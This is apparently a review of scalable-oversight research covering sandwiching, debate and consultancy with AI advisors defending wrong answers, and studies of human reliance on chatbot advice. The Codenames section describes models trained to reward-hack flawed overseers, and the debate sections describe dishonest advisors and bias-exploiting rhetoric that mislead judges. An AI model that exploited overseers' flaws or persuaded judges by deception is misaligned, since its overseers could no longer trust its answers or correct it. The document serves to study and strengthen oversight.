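This guidance did not raise people's scores overall. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance scored slightly but significantly lower than those without it, 72% compared with 74%. The 39 people in the second wave earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and could spend longer on their research, though few did. In that wave, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

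Poor guidance may be part of the reason. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who worked through the whole list could have spent much of their time on suggestions that wouldn't expose the error.

More worryingly, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the wave with bonuses for right answers. Their total shift towards the AI's answer was smaller when it was wrong, so they did pick up some sign of its errors, but not enough to make them less confident in its wrong answers.

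Participants often became more confident because they had found nothing against the AI's answer. One who accepted a wrong answer about evidence law wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding no objection is good evidence for an answer only if participants would probably have found one had the answer been wrong, and in these specialised subjects they often wouldn't have.

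Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but a person who searched fairly and found only sources that agreed with parts of the AI's argument would also have become more confident. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning some people to do the same research without seeing the AI's answer.

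Recchia and colleagues had ten people work without seeing the AI's answers, but recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four to six points in the groups that saw the AI's answer. Seeing the answer may have drawn people towards the AI's own score of 75%, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure of this.

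Their average also shows that GPT-4 was not much more capable on these questions than a person with a search engine. A pair with such similar scores has a good chance of doing better together than apart if they make different mistakes. The participants and GPT-4 did not do better together, and an overseer of a far more capable AI would have less to contribute.

Cotra proposed using the non-experts' work to improve the model, and Recchia and colleagues tried this twice. After the preliminary experiment, they showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversation and told it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions. The best of 192 attempts scored 84.9%, up from 75%, but much of that gain could be luck. Recchia and colleagues suspect that long conversations helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider. They later trained GPT-4o on records of how the two best unaided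 researchers had worked, but this did not improve on asking the model directly.

These null results come from testing two simple forms of help with non-experts answering two-option questions. Recchia and colleagues write that the results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Better guidance or expert judges might produce different results. The researchers recommend that future studies compare any new method with open consultancy, in which people hear the AI argue for the answer it prefers. They knew of no published experiment in which a method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a frontier model.

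### Replacing the person with a model

Experiments like these are slow, because researchers have to test the procedure, recruit people and pay them for long sessions. Artificial sandwiching speeds this up by replacing the non-expert with a language model that can't do the task alone, such as a smaller model or one that can read only part of a long document. Researchers can then test a new method in hours instead of weeks, and recruit people only to test the methods that look promising.

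Replacing the human overseer with a weak model can remove the problem the experiment is meant to study. If the strong model is trying to help and the two models differ only in ability, the weak model will do best by copying the strong model's answers instead of overseeing it. Researchers therefore have to add a conflict, for instance by telling the strong model to argue for a wrong answer, and what they learn depends on how realistic that conflict is. They also learn nothing about how to recruit and train human overseers, or how people and AIs misunderstand each other.

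AI judges may still resemble human judges in some ways. Recchia and colleagues compare their preliminary experiment with a study by Kenton and colleagues that used weak language models as judges. In both, access to arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the overseen model was wrong. When the model was right, this access made the AI judges less accurate but not the human ones. Testing only AI judges would therefore have suggested a trade-off that did not appear with people.

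*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) replaces the overseer with a short program whose flaws the researchers chose. The task is a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A small language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A separate, fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, and stops when it reaches a bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed, but the language model is trained on the reward the overseer gives.

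A flawless overseer checks every word. The "lazy" one skips two of the good words and so underrates some clues. The "negligent" one skips two of the bad words and so overrates some. The "biased" one checks every word but halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words.

In one method for helping the overseer, the model lists the words its clue is meant to suggest, and the overseer checks only whether the guesser would pick them all, which makes up for the overseer's laziness. In a second method, another model points out bad words that the guesser might pick first, and the overseer judges only whether those objections are correct, which makes up for negligence as well. Neither method makes up for bias, because the overseer still makes the final comparison and gets it wrong.

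The researchers also trained some models with an adversarial incentive, an extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would have. Without it, an oversight method might succeed only because the model happened not to find the overseer's weakness. The incentive rewards finding it. The table shows the average true score.

| Overseer | Help | Ordinary training | With adversarial incentive |
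|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | None | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent | Objections from a second model | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | None | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased | Objections from a second model | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Without help, the negligent overseer believed the model trained with the incentive was getting 4.00 words per clue, when the true figure was 1.73. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Objections from a second model almost eliminated the damage from negligence. They also made the drop in the true score much smaller with the biased overseer, but that overseer still misjudged about a third of the clues.

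*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* acknowledges that the protection against negligence follows from how the experiment was coded. A program that skips bad words can't do any harm by skipping them once the method no longer requires it to look for them. The experiment is more informative about how much pressure each method withstands when it doesn't address the overseer's flaw. Researchers don't start with a list of human overseers' flaws, and the post recommends studying how people's final judgements are biased.

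One commenter pointed out that the game was also easier than real oversight because a critic had nothing to gain from a misleading objection. The best objection to a clue was always the bad word most similar to it. A person checking legal or medical work, however, might reject a correct answer because of a convincing but wrong objection.

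## Advisors assigned to argue for a wrong answer

Consultancy and debate experiments test whether people can get the truth from advisors who are trying to win an argument. Researchers tell each advisor which answer to defend, so some advisors have to defend a wrong one. The overseer, usually called the judge, hears from one advisor in consultancy and from two advisors defending opposing answers in debate.

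### How a session works

The human experiments of 2023 and 2024 used questions from QuALITY, the test about short stories that Bowman and colleagues had used for sandwiching. In the version by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read the whole story and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, one right and one tempting but wrong, and the researchers assigned them to the debaters at random. A debate then went as follows:

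1. The judge read the question and both answers, and stated how likely each was to be right.
2. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge saw neither until both were finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer.
3. The judge replied with questions or comments and gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see.
4. The debaters answered one after the other.
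5. The judge either asked for another round or ended the debate, and their latest probabilities became the final decision. Everyone then learned the right answer.

Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so the judge knew those words were in the story, though the debater had chosen which ones to show. Consultancy followed the same steps with one advisor, who had twice as much space and a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

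### Human and AI advisors in 2023

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took turns as advisors and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human advisors, but the judges were always people.

| Advisors | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds |
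|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | 4.2 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

With human advisors, judges did ten points better in debate than in consultancy. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers calculated it as if every session were independent, although the same people took part repeatedly and some debates shared a story or a question. They also added consultancy in June, months after debates began, and the group of participants changed over time. They checked their results with partial controls, but a randomised comparison would have given stronger evidence.

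Judges were best calibrated in human debates, where they tended to be underconfident when they reported less than 90% confidence. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. When they were at least 95% sure in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. In human consultancy, they were also overconfident below 90%.

Human consultants were much better than GPT-4 at defending a wrong answer, convincing the judge 40% of the time compared with 13%. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies revealed which side GPT-4 was on, while judges who found no lie couldn't be sure it was honest. An experiment with an advisor this bad at lying can overstate how well people oversee AI.

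The researchers also examined the sessions with human advisors in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about 25 in each format. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues conclude that as advisors become more skilled, debate should get better and consultancy should get worse. The prediction about debate is less certain because, as they acknowledge, dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. In a third of the debate errors, the judge had also made the avoidable mistake of stopping after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could respond.

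### Null results before and a larger effect after

Two experiments from 2022 found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer and to pick supporting quotes from the story. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question to search the story. Some workers also saw the quotes, and others saw both the quotes and the arguments. Workers were most accurate when they saw the quotes without the arguments.

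The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which might have explained the result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only quotes got 75% right, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments got 72%, which was not a significant difference. Judges could also decline to answer, and when the researchers raised the penalty for mistakes, about 13% of answers were wrong with or without arguments.

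These results don't directly contradict those of Michael and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant quotes and some access to the story. Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one, and their judges had no access to the story. Their study had no condition in which judges received the debaters' quotes without the arguments, so some of the 84% may have come from reading well-chosen quotes.

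*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI advisors. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and chose the most persuasive one. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Each session had three rounds, after which the judge gave a confidence between 5% and 95% and received no feedback.

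These judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. Language model judges scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Human judges in debates were underconfident, though the 95% limit gave them less room for overconfidence than Michael and colleagues' judges had. In one version of debate, the researchers discarded all of their judgments below 75% confidence. The remaining judgments covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate.

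Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges were more accurate when they took part. In the static version they read a finished transcript, and in the interactive version they could comment after each round. Accuracy in debate was the same in both versions, which is surprising, since a judge who asks questions can direct the debaters to points that seem doubtful.

When GPT-4 did the arguing in the 2023 sessions, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suspected that their instructions had not got the model to argue as well as it could. Khan and colleagues may have solved that problem by selecting the best of 16 arguments, but they also used a different model and different judges, so the cause of the different result is uncertain. In separate tests with model judges, they found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate and more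 persuasive consultants made them less accurate, as Michael and colleagues had predicted.

These experiments are dated, because newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo and probably argue and lie better. The results also depended on genuine quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

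### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Debate looks good in these experiments partly because it is compared with consultancy, which does badly partly because researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with such a consultant would score 50%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

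In the 2023 human results, judges were right in 60% of the sessions in which the human consultant defended the wrong answer. If those were half of all sessions, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right in about 88% of the sessions in which the consultant defended the correct answer. The table shows what would happen if those two rates stayed the same and the consultant became more reliable. Debate stays at 84% because the judge hears both sides, whichever answer an AI would have preferred.

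| Consultant defends the right answer | Consultancy | Debate | Always agreeing with the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 85% | 84% | 90% |

If the consultant is right 90% of the time, debate loses its advantage, and a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score higher than judges using either method. Real judges would probably trust a more accurate consultant more, which would raise their score further but make them catch fewer wrong answers. Judges would still catch more of the wrong answers in debate (84%) than in consultancy (60%), assuming those questions were no harder than the rest.

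Michael and colleagues made their advisor wrong half the time to simulate the worst case of training AI on human ratings, in which the AI learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. The 50% rate also makes the two answers equally likely, as they are in debate. Recchia and colleagues note that equal numbers of right and wrong cases give an experiment equal statistical power for both, but that such an experiment can't show whether people become less critical because they know the AI is usually right.

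The alternative is open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. The 2024 essay *Open consultancy* argues that this can work even with an AI that might be scheming against its overseers, if developers train it to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can. Khan disagreed, saying that non-experts struggle to recognise lies in consultancy. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who read only one might accept it, but in a debate the judge would have to compare them.

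### Open consultancy with model judges

The main tests of this dispute used language models as judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions with images. Four models judged the arguments, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers assigned which answers to argue for, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than asking the judge model to answer alone.

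Kenton and colleagues then tested open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it prefers. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In the equivalent form of debate, one debater defended its preferred answer and another had to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, judges did somewhat worse when the first debater was right, but much better when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on reading comprehension was higher with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

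Kenton and colleagues reused sessions from the earlier experiment, selecting those in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model gave when asked directly. The models had therefore not received the training to be convincing that *Open consultancy* had proposed. Recchia and colleagues consider the original proposal a harder baseline, and say that both their work and Kenton and colleagues' found even the easier baseline difficult to beat reliably.

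Open consultancy also has a weakness as a baseline, because the result depends on how honest the AI is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose which answer to defend, chose the right one on more than 90% of school mathematics problems, so a judge could do well by always believing it.

They avoid the problem by measuring the agent score difference, which is how much more a judge believes an honest AI than a lying one. In a small test on 100 mathematics problems, Claude and DeepSeek models, some with a calculator, advised a GPT-4o-mini judge. Debate did best. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help or letting it read an argument without asking questions. Talking to the consultant apparently made this judge easier to mislead. That may be true only of this one small model, but it is a reason to test whether questioning an advisor also makes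 people easier to mislead.

Another baseline is double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other. If debate's only advantage is that the judge hears both sides, double consultancy should work equally well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared the two, again with a model as judge. When each side spoke only once, the two formats looked the same to the judge. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start, but became more accurate with the debate-trained models as training went on. Training to beat an opponent seems to have made the arguments more useful to the judge.

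More recent models have beaten open consultancy, though not consistently. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another decide whether to agree with the solution or criticise it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They tested five pairs of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Their score gave equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge gained little by always agreeing.

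Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges mainly became less likely to approve wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but human overseers may also check less when they have a critic. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the criticism as well as in the answers.

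### Rhetoric and human judges

Debate can work only if judges respond to the evidence more than to the way the debaters present it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment with 369 human judges. Each judge read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the culprit.

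In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. They used anchoring (repeating early information so that it dominates the discussion), logical fallacies, technical jargon, or greater length. They rewrote the truthful side's arguments in some debates and the other side's in others, which let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the strength of the case.

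Overall, the rhetoric moved judges' choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques were similar, ranging from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques worked as a group, but it can't establish which ones were effective.

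The true effect of ordinary rhetoric could be smaller than the study measured. Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six language models, and rewrote any that did not move at least one model in the intended direction. They also gave the longer arguments an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded to the reason rather than the length. Only one side used the technique, but two AI systems trained to win debates would probably both learn it, which might cancel out some of the advantage.

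The accuracy figures may be more worrying. Judges chose the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was only about 52%, barely better than guessing. There were only four stories, and the truthful side spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order may have arisen because the stories where it spoke second were harder. The researchers had also chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often blamed. Because no group judged the cases without a debate, we can't tell whether the debates helped people with hard cases or misled them.

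Only 30% of judges correctly said which side had used biased rhetoric. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising biased rhetoric may help people resist it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the decision, so people who had already rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

### Counting checks that pass

A judge could also ignore how convincing the advisor is and accept an answer only after it passes enough checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how many checks are needed when the person doing them can make mistakes. Their work is mathematical, and language models played both parts in their simulations, so they did not measure human overseers.

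Suppose that a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the AI says. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong also passes. Therefore:

chance that one check passes a false claim ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

chance that a false claim passes n checks ≤ [1 − c × (1 − q)]ⁿ

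A true claim can also fail if the person makes a mistake or an honest AI gives an inadequate reply. If a is the lowest chance of an adequate reply, then:

chance that a true claim passes n checks ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

Adding checks reduces the chance of accepting a false claim but raises the chance of rejecting a true one. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements chosen at random. Suppose the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements and the organiser performs 95% of checks correctly. The faulty schedule passes each check with a probability of up to about 95%, so the organiser must require 62 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. Even if the AI always replied adequately, a correct schedule would be guaranteed only about a 4% chance of passing all 62.

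Stronger checks make the method practical. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can use a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone doing the whole multiplication by hand would get it right about 94% of the time, and so might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Under their assumptions about effort and difficulty, running five quick tests instead would lower that limit to 3.3%, and the person would still accept a right product at least 91% of the time. If the full multiplication were easier than they assume, someone doing it would accept right products more often than with the five tests and reject wrong ones about as often.

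Few questions come with checks like these. A judge who asks a consultant for quotes from a story doesn't know how likely the quotes are to expose a lie, because the consultant chooses them. The value of c is also unknown for most tasks. Researchers could estimate it by giving people checks with known outcomes. An advisor assigned to defend the wrong answer would provide a better test than a cooperative one. An average measured with a cooperative advisor would not be enough, because the bound has to hold even when the AI words its replies to cause mistakes.

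## When a chatbot is randomly right or wrong

Unlike a debate judge, who can compare two sides, someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets a single answer, with little sign of whether it is right. Shaw and Nave tested what people do with such answers in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. They secretly steered a chatbot to be right or wrong at random on each of seven reasoning puzzles.

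The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. When Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong, it gave the wrong answer that first comes to mind.

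### Accuracy followed the advice

In Study 1, 238 people could use the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with the assistant opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles in this study and in Study 3, where some participants received payment and feedback.

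| | No AI | Right advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 14 points in Study 1. That average includes the puzzles on which they never opened the assistant, so the drop was probably about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. This is a large effect, though smaller than readers might expect from the 79.8%. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the wrong advice would have made a mistake anyway.

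People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of its advice was wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about equally confident whether the advice was right or wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI as a tool but keep thinking for themselves. Their experiments recorded people's answers but not how much thought went into them. Shaw and Nave count every case of following wrong advice as surrender, even if the person worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the assistant gave the same answer. People who trusted AI more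 were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle everyone attempted without the assistant, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the assistant available, accuracy fell by almost as much, from 51.9% to 38.9%. The time limit lowered accuracy by eight or nine percentage points among people who opened the assistant at least twice, and by more than 17 among those who used it once or never. Shaw and Nave conclude that good advice protects people from time pressure, but participants chose how much to use the assistant, so frequent and infrequent users may have differed in other ways. The time limit had no reliable effect on how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

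Payment and feedback helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%). In signal-detection terms, these averages imply a sensitivity of about 1.2 with payment and feedback, compared with 0.3 without. The criterion differed much less (about −0.8 compared with −1.0), and people still leaned towards accepting advice.

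Across the three studies, people who consulted the assistant and got wrong advice still reached the right answer 19.7% of the time. This catch rate was 6.2% under time pressure and 37.1% with payment and feedback.

Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, Study 3 can't show which one mattered. Jones and colleagues varied feedback separately, in conversations with an assistant that had been consistently right or consistently wrong. With feedback, the assistant persuaded people 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned from the conversations alone which assistant to trust. Even with feedback, people in their first experiment who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row accepted its answer to the next question 61% of the time, although they had been unsure about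 that question.

### An assistant that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment on its own and gave people the option of saying "I don't know". They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six film questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

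AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. When no money was at stake, it also reduced the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it. Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect generous scoring. The researchers accepted "a car" as the vehicle one character drives, and green, brown or blue as the colour of the turtle. People without AI could therefore score with an obvious guess, while those who copied a more specific wrong answer from the AI got no credit.

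Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. On average, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. People without AI declined 41% when money was at stake. Under the payment rule, these results amount to an average loss of 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

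Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI advice to weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that people can still use their own judgement when they have a reason to, but that small payments are not enough to make them use it as much as they would without AI.

The researchers made the advice almost always wrong so that its accuracy couldn't explain why people said "I don't know" less often. If an assistant is usually right, people may say it less because they have found a good source. In this study, people gave more answers without getting more of them right. The design therefore separates the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of having a correct one.

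Participants could still have expected the AI to help, because they didn't know that the researchers had selected questions it would get wrong, and anyone whose chatbot usually gave good answers had some reason to trust this one. The results show that an available answer changes behaviour and can do harm, but they don't show that people were foolish to use it.

An experiment without right advice also can't measure calibration. Someone who rejects everything the AI says would get a perfect score, and so would someone who can spot every error. Researchers can tell them apart by including some right advice and seeing who accepts it. Similarly, an average confidence of 76% is far too high for this assistant but would suit one that was right three-quarters of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually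 right. Shaw and Nave's design is better for studying oversight because it randomly mixes right and wrong advice, so it can measure how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

### People who trust themselves too much

Other experiments find that people follow AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. With each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 90% of the statements rated at 90% were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants could search online, and they learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance to win $20.

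Participants judged 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, scoring 62% on statements it gave a 50% chance of being true. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. Moehring said people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*).

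They also spent less time on these statements, about 40% less when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when its estimate was 50%. Saving effort would have made sense if they had then accepted the AI's judgement, but some of them overruled it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information. Trusting that information too much was a bigger problem.

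To measure this, the researchers estimated how people combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence. A simple version of the model uses log-odds:

log-odds of final belief = b × log-odds of the AI's estimate + c × log-odds from the person's own evidence

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources err independently, b and c should both be 1. The estimates were 0.8 for b and 1.6 for c, so people gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. Suppose a statement has a 90% chance of being true according to the AI and a 20% chance according to a person's own evidence, correctly weighed. Combining the two correctly gives 69%, so the person should call the statement true. With the estimated weights, the person would get 39% and call it false.

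Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI. The researchers assumed that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and they had not planned this analysis in advance. The raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own evidence well but neglected the AI's.

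In a second stage, with 2,000 people, the AI's estimates raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Accuracy reached 74.9% when the AI decided alone whenever it was confident and people decided the rest. A better AI would leave people with less to add. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, got 86.4% right alone. From their participants' earlier behaviour, they predict that people who saw its estimates and made the final decisions would score 83.0%.

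### Both mistakes in the same data

Guo and colleagues argue that people can rely on an AI both too much and too little, because following it too rarely is a separate failure from following it on the wrong questions.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people opened the assistant and followed its advice on only about 50% of the puzzles where right advice was available, and on 42% of those where wrong advice was available. The next table shows what would happen if people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant.

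| Assistant is right | Person alone | Person with the assistant | Always following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% of the time | 46% | 61% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 46% | 67% | 90% |

With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, these people would still accept four out of five wrong answers they saw, yet score 23 points below the deference baseline. In practice, they would probably consult a better assistant more often once they learned how good it was.

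The experiments also differed in how much people could find out for themselves, which could push them towards one mistake or the other. The fact-checkers could search online, and got 69% right without the AI's estimates. The people answering film questions knew very little, and without AI their confidence averaged only 30%. People who have no evidence of their own can't be overconfident in it. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, such a person would settle on 85% after seeing an AI estimate of 90%. That would explain why people accept an AI's estimate about an obscure film but overrule it on a statement they have just looked up. But in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues on guessing ages from photographs, people moved too little towards the AI when they were unsure and too much when they had been sure.

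The form of the advice may also matter. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave reasons for its tempting wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues showed people only a number, which gave them no reason to doubt what they had found in a search but did indicate when the AI was likely to be wrong. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave its wrong answers confidently, and because its errors were random, people couldn't use its answer on one puzzle to predict whether it would be right on the next.

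People could also choose whether to open Shaw and Nave's assistant, whereas everyone in the fact-checking experiment saw the AI's estimate. That choice can't be the whole explanation, because people almost stopped saying "I don't know" even when Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people the same questions and showing them either a number or a written argument from an advisor that is right 50% or 90% of the time.

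### Is it a mistake to follow advice one can't check?

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who had an assistant that was wrong half the time got an average of 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people without one. At the rates they used and followed it, they would have gained from any assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time. These averages don't support the conclusion in Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the work that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI."

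Deference became a worse choice when people were better at the puzzles themselves. With payment and feedback, they got 64.2% right alone and 63.3% with the assistant. The assistant would have had to be right about 53% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

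*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging a person's decision to accept or reject an AI's advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if they accept advice whenever they should expect the AI to do better than they would. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the rare occasion when it is wrong, they have made a mistake by the first standard but a good decision by the second. Fok prefers the second because nobody can know the outcome in advance.

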